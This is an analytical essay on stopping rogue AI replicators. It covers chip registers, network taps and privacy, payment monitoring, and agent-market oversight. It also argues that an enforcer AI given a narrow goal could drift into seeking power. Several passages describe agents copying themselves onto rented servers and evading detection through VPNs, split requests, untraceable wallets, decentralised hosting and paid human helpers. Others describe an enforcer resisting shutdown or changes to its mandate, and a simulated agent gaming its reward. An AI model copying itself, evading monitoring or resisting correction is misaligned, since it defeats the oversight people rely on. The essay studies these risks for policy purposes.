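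A reader made this objection in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement. He expected that researchers who could communicate freely would probably discover an algorithm that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware, so he wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. Another commenter replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, so limiting compute would slow that progress too. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter limits given enough political support, but warned that they would damage public debate about AI risks. If the objection is right, enforcers would have a reason to control what scientists tell each other as well as monitor chips.

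### Xanax and cocaine

Several critics called Plan A's chip rules a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that governments already regulate many products this way, including addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies must also show that they are secure against theft. Each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors in the state can consult. Doctors and patients face a lot of paperwork and occasional severe shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, and the system has not turned the United States into a police state. Chips should be easier to control because fewer, larger companies make them.

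Alexander suggests that Plan A would move chip making from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how annoying its regulation is. These figures are guesses. His own estimate was a rise from the 40th percentile to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted expected a rise from the 20th to the 95th. Even if the expert is right, most of the burden would fall on chip makers and data centres, and few other people would notice.

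The comparison is a good defence of Plan A but a weaker defence of trying to prevent every replicator. Millions of Americans misuse prescription stimulants or sedatives every year, and the rules still count as reasonably successful because no single stolen pill can cause a disaster. The rules show that a government can keep most of a product in licensed hands without watching everyone, but not that it could account for every pill.

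Alexander also mentions the ban on cocaine, which went worse. It led to police raids without warning, street searches and dogs sniffing luggage at airports. Like cocaine, open-weight models are easy to hide and many people want them, but copying one costs almost nothing. The 54 gigabytes of Qwen3.6-27B fit on a cheap memory stick. Plan A avoids a similar crackdown by leaving existing copies alone. Alexander can therefore say that nobody will check your computer for them, but an enforcer that had to prevent every replicator could not promise this.

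Redesigning consumer chips so that they cannot train AI would not help such an enforcer either, because people would still want to run AI on their own computers. The enforcer would need chips that run only officially approved models. A chip could do this without reporting anything to the government, but somebody would have to decide which models everyone else could run at home.

### What the law already tracks

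Much of the machinery for tracking chips, Alexander argues, already exists. He lists five requirements that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026, six months before Plan A appeared:

- Chip makers have to carry out know-your-customer checks.
- They have to prove that their customers do the same with their own customers.
- They have to certify that customers have agreed not to disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips without informing the US government.
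- They have to certify the physical security of their customers' customers.
- They have to send the chips to an outside laboratory, which confirms that they are no more powerful than reported.

These rules are narrower than the list suggests, because they were part of a policy for selling certain chips to China, as Alexander mentions later in the essay. They show that the government can impose detailed checks on chip makers, but they do not create a register of chips that American companies buy and use in the United States.

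Export rules already cover some consumer hardware. The United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, and CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that the tighter rules of October 2023 required permission to export certain consumer graphics processors to some countries. Owners of these cards in the United States did not have to register them.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would track advanced AI chips after they are sold. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that these chips have a mechanism for checking their location before companies export them. Exporters would have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or had been tampered with. This would help catch smugglers, but it would not reveal what a chip was running, so it would not detect a replicator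 using a stolen account in a properly licensed data centre.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came closer to a domestic register. It required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or tens of thousands of H100 chips, so the rule would have been of little use against replicators. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

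Current enforcement falls far short of finding 98.5% of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip). The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. This shows how many chips can go missing when a government tries to track them in a country that does not cooperate. Under Plan A, the Chinese government would help find these chips, which should make the search much easier.

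Some improvements would be fairly quick. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks the government could introduce in about a year. IFP, another US think tank, recommends that the office in charge of export controls track sales of American chips.

### Who can read what the chips are doing

A deeper objection to Plan A is that monitors could read all AI activity once the chips were in licensed data centres. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan would give governments physical access to this activity, in plain text, through optical taps, which copy the signal passing through a fibre. If people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan political campaigns, as the plan predicts, then access to all AI activity means access to almost everything. The critic compares this to letting the government see every file on your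 computer.

Plan A does provide some privacy through "zero data retention", under which AI companies do not store what consumers type or what the AI answers. By the critic's account, the plan sets these limits for the whole world:

| Privacy rule | Maximum compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 |
| A weaker, probabilistic version | 100 million |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion |

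If the world reached all three limits, full privacy would apply to about one-millionth of the compute, and the weaker version to about a thousandth. These are limits for a much larger future economy, so the shares could be quite different in the early years. The 100 million H100-equivalents in the second row are already several times the computing power of all the AI chips in the United States and China at the end of 2025. But the critic adds that only relatively weak AIs could run privately, and that the ban on new open-weight models would leave people without a good alternative at home. The plan also has no mechanism to stop either country from abandoning the privacy rules, although it has elaborate ones to stop them from abandoning the deal.

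Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would probably be worse under the other proposed plans, apart from a complete shutdown of AI development. He argued that Plan A would have more companies and countries at the frontier, and that the public would see much more of how they trained and regulated AI, which would make abuse harder. He conceded that the United States and China could start with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version without the privacy rules. But he thought governments could do the same under any plan, and asked whether the critic had a better way to stop them. He also said Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private use of AI.

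This last concession is sensible for Plan A, which mainly has to detect training. It would be much riskier for enforcers looking for replicators, because a replicator runs in the same way as any other AI model. The more compute people can use without anyone seeing what it is running, the more places a replicator could run undetected. Privacy and detection would conflict less if a data centre could prove which model was running without revealing what users typed, and researchers are working on ways to do this.

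Another commenter doubted that the privacy rules would survive the negotiations. He argued that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, there is a similar plan that gives more power to whoever carries it out, and that governments would have reason to prefer the second plan. His example was Plan A without zero data retention. He thought voters could insist on the better version, but he was pessimistic that they would.

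The AI policy researcher Séb Krier made the related criticism that network taps and the ability to shut down most training would give the state tools for repression. He argued that the plan's checks would detect countries breaking the deal but wouldn't prevent governments from abusing it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the US government can already see what happens in American data centres if it wants to, and can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. It argues that the taps would spread power by letting foreign governments and the public see what only the US government can see today.

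The reply works better for training than for private conversations. If the public could see how companies trained their models, a government would find it harder to build a secret loyalty into one. But nobody would want to publish what millions of people had asked their AI about their health or their employer, so the public could not watch that part of the system in the same way. Permanent taps also make surveillance easier. A government that has to demand data from a company may face a refusal, a court case or a leak to the press, and it avoids most of these obstacles once the taps are in place.

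In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi is more sympathetic to the plan but does not endorse it. He replies that dealing with large dangers often has real downsides, and that people should not treat every restriction on compute as authoritarianism. He invites critics of the plan's methods to suggest better ones.

The power to halt chips also raises the question of who decides when to use it. Plan A relies on each country being able to destroy the other's compute, a threat similar to nuclear deterrence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements before a country carries out that threat. In one episode of the scenario, the US president and Xi Jinping argue over the phone until they agree to ban a risky kind of research. The critic adds that radar can show whether a country has launched nuclear missiles, but experts would probably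 disagree about whether an AI had become dangerous.

This objection is especially serious for replicators because the two governments may not have time to talk before one of them acts. If a fast outbreak seemed to be starting in Chinese data centres, an American enforcer might have only a few hours to decide whether to halt the chips. Waiting might let the replicator spread beyond control, but acting on a false alarm could disable much of China's AI industry and lead China to do the same to the United States.

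## Watching networks and payments

A chip register would miss replicators that never take over a chip. An agent can rent an ordinary server and pay a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to use a model that runs in the company's own data centre. An inspector checking those chips would find an approved model answering a paying customer.

### A replicator that fits in 50 kilobytes

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, uses OpenClaw as its example, a free program that turns a language model into an agent able to work for long periods. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished by a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that hold its instructions and memories. In the post's harmless example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account at the hosting company DigitalOcean to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, adds its own files and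 starts the program. The two agents would be rogue replicators if they went on to open accounts and make further copies that nobody had approved.

According to the post, such agents would probably do much less harm than a model that copies its own weights. The post compares them to computer viruses, with scams, spam and wasted computing power as the likely harms. They also depend on companies that can refuse to serve them. If every copy used the same company's model, that company could stop them all by closing their accounts.

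But an agent can change models. *Persona self-replication experiment*, from April 2026, reports that a persona could move from one model to others "with decent fidelity" if it could fine-tune the new model and had some help from Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the March post, only the most sophisticated models could keep such an agent going for long, so there were few companies to watch. As open-weight models catch up, more agents will be able to run without an account at an AI company.

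A hosted agent still needs several things from outside, and each leaves a trace with somebody.

| What it needs | Trace | Who holds the trace |
|---|---|---|
| A server | An account and a program that runs day and night | Hosting company |
| A model | An account and the text of every request | AI company |
| Money | Card payments, bank transfers or entries on a public blockchain | Banks, card companies, anyone who reads the blockchain |
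| Connections | Addresses, times and amounts of data | Internet providers |
| Human helpers | Messages and payments to individuals | Messaging services, banks |

A rogue agent may not need to earn money at first, because some hosting companies have free plans and some owners give their agents a credit card. Later it could do odd jobs online, issue a cryptocurrency token or run scams. People might help because the agent paid or persuaded them, or because they liked the idea. The post mentions a developer who wants to release self-replicating agents on purpose.

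Few of these traces are suspicious on their own. A copy would look to a hosting company like any other web application that calls a language model. The post suggests that hosting companies look for servers that make such calls often, that AI companies learn to recognise requests from rogue agents, and that financial companies consider stricter identity checks when an agent seems to be using an account. The post also notes that it may become very hard to tell rogue agents from lawful ones, which work for a responsible human.

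### What encryption leaves visible

Internet providers can see how much data a machine sends without reading any of it. This can help them detect a replicator that carries its own weights, since few households upload as much in a night as the 54 gigabytes of Qwen3.6-27B. A hosted agent is harder to detect because it is only 50 kilobytes, smaller than most photographs. Even a replicator with large weights could avoid the upload by having each new machine download an open-weight model from a public site, as thousands of hobbyists do.

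Destinations reveal somewhat more. A machine that tries to connect to thousands of unfamiliar addresses is probably looking for other machines to break into, and providers can notice this from the addresses alone. But a hosted agent doesn't need to do this. It connects to a hosting company and an AI company, as a customer-service chatbot does. If it uses a virtual private network (VPN), its internet provider sees only the VPN's address.

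The content of the traffic would be the best evidence, since it would include the instruction to make another copy. Encryption hides the content of most internet traffic from the companies that carry it, but an AI company has to decrypt a request to answer it. Enforcers could therefore catch many hosted agents without weakening encryption for everyone, though the AI companies would have to scan their other customers' requests too. An agent could try to avoid detection by splitting its work into harmless-looking pieces and sending them through different accounts.

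If the agent runs an open-weight model on a rented chip, no AI company sees the requests. The hosting company might be able to inspect the machine's memory, although some data-centre chips, including the H100, can encrypt that too. Network monitoring therefore works best against replicators that scan for victims or move large files. For small hosted agents, the companies that sell them services hold the useful evidence.

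### Who is behind the account

Banks have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. For a company, they also have to find out who owns or controls it. Cloud companies often ask for much less, such as an email address, a phone number and a payment card, so they rely on the checks made by the bank that issued the card. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but not American ones.

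These checks establish who opened an account, who may not be the one using it. Alice's agent passes them because Alice did, and an agent that logs in with a stolen password passes them too. The checks are also vulnerable to forgery. In November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that collects reports from banks, warned banks about fraudsters who use deepfakes.

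The US government is moving to loosen one of these checks. Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File*, reports a November proposal under which banks and brokers would no longer have to re-verify a business customer's owners each time it opens another account. FinCEN counts about 5.5 million account openings a year by companies and other legal entities. A replicator that had taken over a real company's account would face one fewer check when opening another, though under the old rule the bank would probably have found only the company's innocent owner.

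A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet in a fraction of a second without any identity check, since a wallet is little more than a secret key. If the hosting company accepts cryptocurrency, the replicator can also avoid the checks that usually apply when exchanging it for ordinary money. But most blockchains are public, so investigators who identify one wallet can follow its payments to others. The companies behind the main dollar-linked tokens can also freeze them in any wallet, and the GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, requires issuers to be able to do this. A replicator could avoid these tokens, and *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that agents might create new tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones.

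Decentralised rental markets remove the hosting company as well. On Akash Network, which has offered graphics chips since 2023, many separate owners rent out their machines and customers can pay from a wallet. In early 2026, a project called Moltbunker advertised encrypted hosting on which AI agents could replicate "without centralized gatekeepers". According to the post, Moltbunker is probably a scam, but a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

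Payment systems for agents could widen the gap or narrow it. Coinbase's x402, released in May 2025, lets a program pay for an online service directly from a wallet, without opening an account with the seller, so a replicator would need only money to use it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, attaches a signed record of what a human authorised the agent to buy, so a replicator would need a human's authorisation or a convincing fake.

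### Fifty-six years of bank reports

Financial monitoring is the best-measured example of a government watching nearly everyone's transactions to find a few criminals. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report large cash ones. The Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, so surveillance of ordinary transactions grew for half a century without requiring a vote. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, calculates that the equivalent threshold in 2023 would have been about $72,880. With that threshold, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports in every year since 2014.

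Congress and the Treasury also extended the system on purpose. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, call its history "a largely one-way ratchet".

| Year | Extension |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Congress makes money laundering a federal crime, mainly to fight the drug trade |
| 1992 | Congress lets the Treasury require reports of any transaction a bank finds suspicious |
| 1994 | Money services businesses, such as money transmitters, have to register |
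| 2001 | After the September 11 attacks, the system also targets terrorist financing |
| 2013 | FinCEN declares that the rules cover cryptocurrency |
| 2016 | Banks have to identify the people behind certain companies |

Some of these extensions followed from earlier ones. People split their deposits to stay under $10,000, so Congress banned that. As banks watched more closely, dirty money could move to businesses that did not, so Congress extended the rules to those businesses too. But Judge and Kashyap report that supervision of money services businesses remained weak, and that few cryptocurrency businesses seem to have complied for years after 2013. Other extensions came only after a crisis. Banks had strongly resisted new duties to check their customers, but accepted them with little opposition after September 11.

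The latest purpose is immigration. In June 2026 FinCEN gave banks a list of more than a dozen "red flags" for identifying customers in the country illegally, according to AP's *Treasury warns banks of 'red flags'* (2026). The U.S. Treasury also encouraged banks to send Immigration and Customs Enforcement tips about employers of unauthorised workers. Banks had lobbied successfully against a stricter order that would have made them record every customer's citizenship.

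The US has dropped one plan to expand financial surveillance and may relax some existing rules. Banks have to keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more and pass on the sender's details. A 2020 proposal would have lowered that threshold to $250 for transfers across the US border. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* notes that it would also have applied the rules to cryptocurrency. Regulators withdrew the proposal in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). The Treasury is also considering higher thresholds for reports, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), and a Senate bill, the *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), would raise the thresholds for cash reports.

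FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity, or about 72,000 reports a day. Investigators never look at most of the cash reports. GAO found that in 2023 they accessed less than 3% of those filed over the previous ten years. As early as 1994, GAO told Congress that the volume made the data difficult and expensive to analyse.

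Still, nearly all the law enforcement agencies with direct access told GAO that the cash reports were important to their work. The IRS (2026) says its criminal investigators searched the database in 94% of their cases. According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the criminal investigations the IRS opened in 2025 had a main suspect who appeared in at least one report, but only 11.7% began with a report. The system seems to be much better at providing information about people already under suspicion than at finding new suspects.

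Nobody knows how much crime all this prevents. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his worldwide figures of about $3 billion intercepted out of $3 trillion a year, at a cost to businesses of over $300 billion. Pol warns that the data are too poor for definite conclusions. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) cites estimates between 0.1% and 1.1%, which leave out any crime the rules deterred.

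Fracassi and colleagues also ran the best available test of whether stricter rules work. An international body evaluates each country's rules about once a decade, on a schedule fixed long in advance, and countries make most of their improvements around that time. This let the researchers compare countries under evaluation with countries still awaiting theirs. Detected cases of money laundering rose by 31%, but the researchers found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the next four years. They caution that the crime data are noisy, that four years may be too short, and that better detection could hide a fall in crime.

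Judge and Kashyap consider the system an obvious improvement on having no rules. Anthony (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, made a compatible criticism, telling Congress that there was "a complete lack of oversight" of the government's side of the system.

### What the record implies for catching a replicator

Suppose a population of replicators on rented machines would double every month if nobody interfered. It would shrink only if enforcers removed more than half the copies each month. If they removed 1.1%, the highest estimate for dirty money, the population would reach 1,000 copies only about five days later than with no enforcement. Intercepting 1% of criminal money can still be worthwhile because society survives the other 99%, but the remaining replicators would keep multiplying.

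The comparison is rough, because a share of money is not a share of copies. Money launderers can put their money into almost anything, whereas a replicator has to keep buying servers or access to a model, so enforcers could concentrate on the companies that sell these. But current bank rules would be badly suited to catching replicators. More than four-fifths of the reports mentioned above concern cash, which a replicator has no use for. At the prices that Air and colleagues quote, one copy's machine costs at most about $1,440 a month, well below the $3,000 threshold for transfers, and an agent that only calls a commercial model can use a server that costs a few dollars. A thousand copies would pay up to $1.4 million a month, but this would stand out only to someone who could tell that the thousand customers were connected.

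Reports are also slow. PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* describes a temporary order of March 2026 that lowered the threshold for reporting cash transactions to $1,000 in some areas but gave businesses 30 days to report. That is too slow to stop the fastest replicators, but those break into machines instead of paying for them, so faster reports wouldn't catch them either. A 30-day delay could still leave time to catch slower replicators that have to earn money to rent machines. AI could also speed up the search. In June 2026 two congressmen urged FinCEN to let banks use it throughout their monitoring, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026).

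Two of FinCEN's programmes are more encouraging because they start from a specific lead. One helps victims of online fraud recover stolen money. In fiscal 2025 its partners froze half of the $363 million reported to it. A replicator that funded itself with stolen credit cards would cause such complaints, though one that earned money honestly would not. The other programme lets investigators ask financial institutions whether they hold accounts for named suspects. Investigators made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive replies, an average of more than nine per suspect.

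Enforcers who had found one copy of a replicator could ask every hosting company and bank about accounts linked to it, much as health workers traced the contacts of smallpox patients. The companies would still have to keep records on all their customers, but enforcers would read only a few of those records. They would need another way to find the first copy, and the search would fail wherever the money passed through a wallet that nobody could link to the other accounts.

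To catch a large share of copies from payments alone, enforcers would have to examine purchases of a few dollars, identify every cloud customer and link accounts across companies. Judge and Kashyap expect effective monitoring, civil liberties and access to banking to conflict with one another eventually, although they think the present system could improve a good deal before that happens.

### Watching agents instead of people

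A narrower design would monitor AI agents but not people's bank accounts. *Distributional AGI Safety*, published in December 2025 by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes such a system for markets in which agents trade with one another. The researchers were mainly worried that many limited agents could jointly become as capable as a general AI without anyone noticing, but several of their measures would also hinder replicators.

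Agents would trade inside a controlled market with a few guarded connections to the outside world. Every agent, including those that other agents helped create, would have an unforgeable digital identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. A tamper-proof ledger would record agents' actions. Software would monitor the market in real time for warning signs, such as an agent creating new agents unusually fast, and could automatically quarantine the agent responsible. In an emergency, overseers could pause all non-essential activity.

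Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed limit, as bank customers did with the $10,000 threshold. They therefore want some of the triggers to be secret and to change over time. This would make the system harder to evade, but it would also make it harder to challenge, because a business whose agents were stopped might never learn which rule they had broken.

The main difficulty is that a rogue replicator would have no reason to join the market, since it could rent servers from outside sellers who deal with people and companies. To refuse unregistered agents, these sellers would have to tell agents from people, so everyone who wanted a server would have to prove that they were human. Cryptographic credentials could in principle prove this without revealing the person's name, but a replicator could pay a human helper to lend it a credential.

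Inside the market, watching agents also means watching their owners. If your agent books your medical appointments, negotiates your salary and donates to a political party, a complete record of its actions shows your medical care, pay and politics under your legal name. This matters little while people use agents for a few errands, but the record reveals more as they delegate more. Tomašev and colleagues add that some groups of agents may hire humans for particular tasks, in which case the ledger would record those people's work too.

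The two kinds of monitoring are easiest to keep apart if the monitors see only what they need to detect copying. They could see an agent's ID number, how much computing power it uses and how many other agents it has started. A separate body could keep the owners' names and release them only with a court order. Car number plates work somewhat like this, since a passer-by can read the plate but cannot look up the owner. But this separation can erode. Number plates have hardly changed, yet cameras that read every passing plate have given police in many places a record of where people drive.

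Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, could capture the central parts of their system and use them as a weapon. Krier, one of the five authors, criticised Plan A's network taps for a similar reason. The authors call for ways to keep the overseers accountable but do not specify any. A rule that kept owners' names sealed would help only while the government respected it, and the Treasury needed no new law to ask banks to look for unauthorised workers.

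## How a narrow enforcement goal widens into control

An enforcer's powers can grow because people order it, as when the Treasury asked banks to look for unauthorised workers. They can also grow because each extra power helps the enforcer do its existing task. Suppose a government tells an AI enforcer to minimise the yearly chance that a rogue replicator escapes, without mentioning privacy, cost or limits. The enforcer starts by watching the big cloud companies, which leaves a 1% chance of an escape each year.

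### Six powers that would help

The enforcer first gains by monitoring more machines. Replicators could still hide at smaller hosting companies and in university clusters, so the enforcer asks for access to those too. Few people would object, because the machines belong to organisations, most of which already keep logs.

The enforcer cannot inspect some machines, such as gaming computers at home and rented chips that encrypt their memory, but it can reduce their number by banning powerful private hardware and any encryption it cannot read. Once encryption is itself an offence, the enforcer no longer has to find out whether an encrypted machine hosts a replicator. A student who encrypts a thesis project then counts as a correct detection instead of a false alarm, despite being no more dangerous than before.

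An enforcer that waits until the first copy starts has only about nine hours to act against the fastest replicators. It may gain weeks by stepping in earlier, when somebody downloads an open-weight model, rents chips and writes software for copying files between servers. But many people do these things for ordinary reasons. If one in 1,000 of them would go on to release a replicator, the enforcer would have to stop 999 harmless projects to prevent one release.

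A replicator may also need people to lend it a credential or open an account. To restrain these helpers, the enforcer has to know whom a suspected replicator talks to and what it offers them. It also has to police speech as well as software, because it must decide whether somebody who argues online that AI systems should be free is expressing an opinion or recruiting helpers.

The fifth power is control over its own sensors. Theft, maintenance or a court order could each shut down a monitor, and the enforcer would lose the information it provided. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced goal-seeking systems would protect their goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption. An enforcer with this tendency would want to influence who may enter the buildings that house its monitors, and perhaps which court orders apply to them.

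A badly written goal could have the opposite effect. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) cites a simulated agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. An enforcer scored on how few escapes it detects could likewise do well by not looking. Its designers would therefore want the goal to refer to actual escapes, which would give the enforcer a reason to guard its sensors.

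The enforcer also gains by resisting changes to its mandate. If a parliament votes to protect home computers from inspection, more replicators will escape, so the enforcer will do worse by its only measure. Switching it off would be worse still by that measure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if an agent must keep operating to achieve a goal, an early shutdown by definition makes it achieve less of that goal, whatever else it wants. The paper concedes that this establishes only an incentive. Whether the agent acts on it depends on how strong the incentive is and what else the agent cares about.

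Suppose each of the six powers halves the remaining risk of an escape. The first cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, which prevents one escape every 200 years on average. The sixth cuts it from about 0.031% to 0.016%, which prevents one every 6,400 years. Most people would refuse to give up control of the enforcer for so small a gain. But an enforcer that counts only escapes has no reason to decline the sixth power, because the gain is still above zero. This is true even if the enforcer is not malicious and does not value power for its own sake.

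However, the enforcer needs the ability to take these powers. A program that can only disconnect machines at one cloud company cannot ban encryption or overrule a parliament. It can at most recommend a ban and leave the decision to people. The enforcer could carry out the whole sequence without human approval only if it were already very capable and controlled much more than a disconnect switch.

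### How much watching is worth its cost

A small model shows how much depends on what the goal includes. Let c be coverage, p the yearly chance of an escape if nobody watches, and L the harm an escape would do. Let k be the yearly cost to society, in lost privacy and freedom, of watching everything. The total yearly cost is

pL(1 − c) + kc²

The first term is the expected harm from escapes, which falls as coverage rises. The second is the harm from intrusion, which rises with the square of coverage because sensible enforcers would start with the least private machines, in data centres, and finish with the most private, in homes. Going from no coverage to 10% adds 0.01k to this second term, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.19k.

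A little more coverage saves harm at the rate pL and adds intrusion at the rate 2kc. The best coverage is where the two rates are equal, or complete coverage if they never meet:

c* = min(1, pL/2k)

If k is 1, L measures the harm of an escape in years of total surveillance. An L of 100 means one escape would do as much harm as a century of total surveillance. The results below are for a 1% yearly chance of an escape.

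| Harm of an escape (L) | Best coverage | Best coverage if the goal leaves out intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 100% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

When L is 100, watching nothing and watching everything each result in a total harm of 1, while watching half results in 0.75. For an enforcer whose goal leaves out intrusion, k is zero, so it wants complete coverage even if an escape would do little harm.

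A goal that counts intrusion as a harm can still lead to total surveillance. Somebody who thinks an escape could end civilisation might set L at a million. Even if the yearly chance of an escape were only one in 10,000, pL/2k would be 50, far above the level at which complete coverage becomes best. That person would favour total surveillance even if they cared about privacy as much as anyone else. Their disagreement with people who want less surveillance would be about how much harm replicators could do, and rewriting the AI's instructions would not settle it.

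The model is also wrong if outbreaks die out above a coverage threshold, because in it every increase in coverage helps equally. With an R0 of 5 and perfect removal, that threshold is 80%. Suppose that an escape does its full harm below 80% coverage and none above it. Coverage between zero and 80% is then wasted, as is any beyond 80%, so the choice is between watching nothing, with an expected loss of pL, and watching 80%, with a loss of 0.64. At an L of 50 and a 1% yearly chance of an escape, watching nothing is best, whereas the best coverage in the first model was 25%. At an L of 100 the best coverage is 80%, and it stays there even if L is a million.

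Unlike a privacy term, a threshold therefore limits surveillance no matter how terrible an escape would be. But the enforcer has to know where the threshold is. If R0 might be 20, the threshold could be 95%, and an enforcer that puts no value on privacy would watch everything to be safe. The same problem arises if the enforcer is told only to keep the number of copies falling. If it must be as certain as possible that the number is falling, more power always helps, so its instructions also need to say how much certainty is enough.

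The surveillance system could also cause a catastrophe, as Tabarrok feared. Suppose that each year there is a chance qc that somebody captures the system and does harm M. The best coverage is then (pL − qM)/2k, as long as this lies between zero and one. At an L of 200, where full coverage was best in the first model, the best coverage falls to half if qM is half of pL, and to zero if the two are equal. Nobody can measure any of these quantities well, but anyone who argues for total surveillance without counting M is assuming that the system itself poses no risk.

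### A nightwatchman for every star

Forethought's essay *A nightwatchman on every probe* (26 August 2026) proposes an enforcer for colonies in distant space, with overwhelming power but a deliberately narrow purpose. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay's reasoning closely resembles the surveillance argument. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out and respond, so punishment after the event would fail. With billions of galaxies, even a very rare disaster would happen somewhere.

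The essay addresses three dangers that one rogue star system could create for everyone else. The system might waste enormous resources in a race to claim territory, create suffering on an astronomical scale, or destroy the universe, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all particles in its path. The essay proposes that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", an idea it takes from a brief remark in a supplement to *AI 2040*. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people and property and does nothing else.

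Each nightwatchman would keep an unchallengeable advantage over everyone in its colony. It would enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. The inhabitants would otherwise govern themselves. No probe could leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman on board.

Enforcing even this short code requires a lot of monitoring. To keep its advantage, the nightwatchman might have to monitor industrial growth and check that every new superintelligence was either aligned with it or unable to interfere. To enforce the code, it or a trusted delegate would probably have to audit how people use computing power. According to the essay, every large industrial facility might plausibly need monitoring. The essay also expands the nightwatchman's role. It could enforce contracts between star systems if the parties wanted,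 and it might collect taxes to fund public goods.

Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. Sending out the nightwatchmen would lock in their code. Code that was too broad or too hard to change could block moral and social progress. Rogue actors would get around code that was too narrow, or rewrite code that was too easy to change. A bug shared by identical nightwatchmen would put every colony at risk. Varied designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. The nightwatchman also copies itself to every new colony, so if its lawful authorities lost control of it, it would become a rogue replicator that nobody could remove.

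The essay suggests several limits. Monitoring could be stricter for vacuum decay, which could end the universe, than for unpaid taxes, where a few evaders would do far less harm. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies are too far apart to affect one another, although this would not prevent astronomical suffering. Humanity could also delay sending probes until it has thought carefully about the code.

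The case for a nightwatchman depends on whether it would stay within its code. Forethought thinks nobody should trust a current government with such power, because a system for catching terrorists can also find dissidents. Forethought expects people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI with a precisely specified task. Without strong guarantees of this kind, Forethought writes of the nightwatchman, "we would probably oppose it".

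That condition is a serious obstacle to using the proposal as a model for stopping replicators on Earth, because the guarantees do not exist and the replicators might arrive soon. The case for acting in advance is also weaker on Earth, where help can come from another continent within seconds.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the separate proposal for a peacekeeper on Earth, shows how easily a designer can add duties to a minimal task. Its night watchman would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, but it would also stop countries from claiming parts of space too early, prevent entrenched authoritarianism and block "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion. Each duty is reasonable on its own, but to recognise extortion, the night watchman would have to follow diplomatic negotiations and judge which threats were legitimate, a much broader job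 than watching for armies.

### Do most goals lead to power?

The six steps are a special case of a general claim about AI. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He also argued that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His examples include acquiring resources and self-preservation, since an agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to cure cancer both achieve more if nobody switches them off.

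*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this claim. It defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over many possible goals. The agent in its model always acts optimally and moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives some reward.

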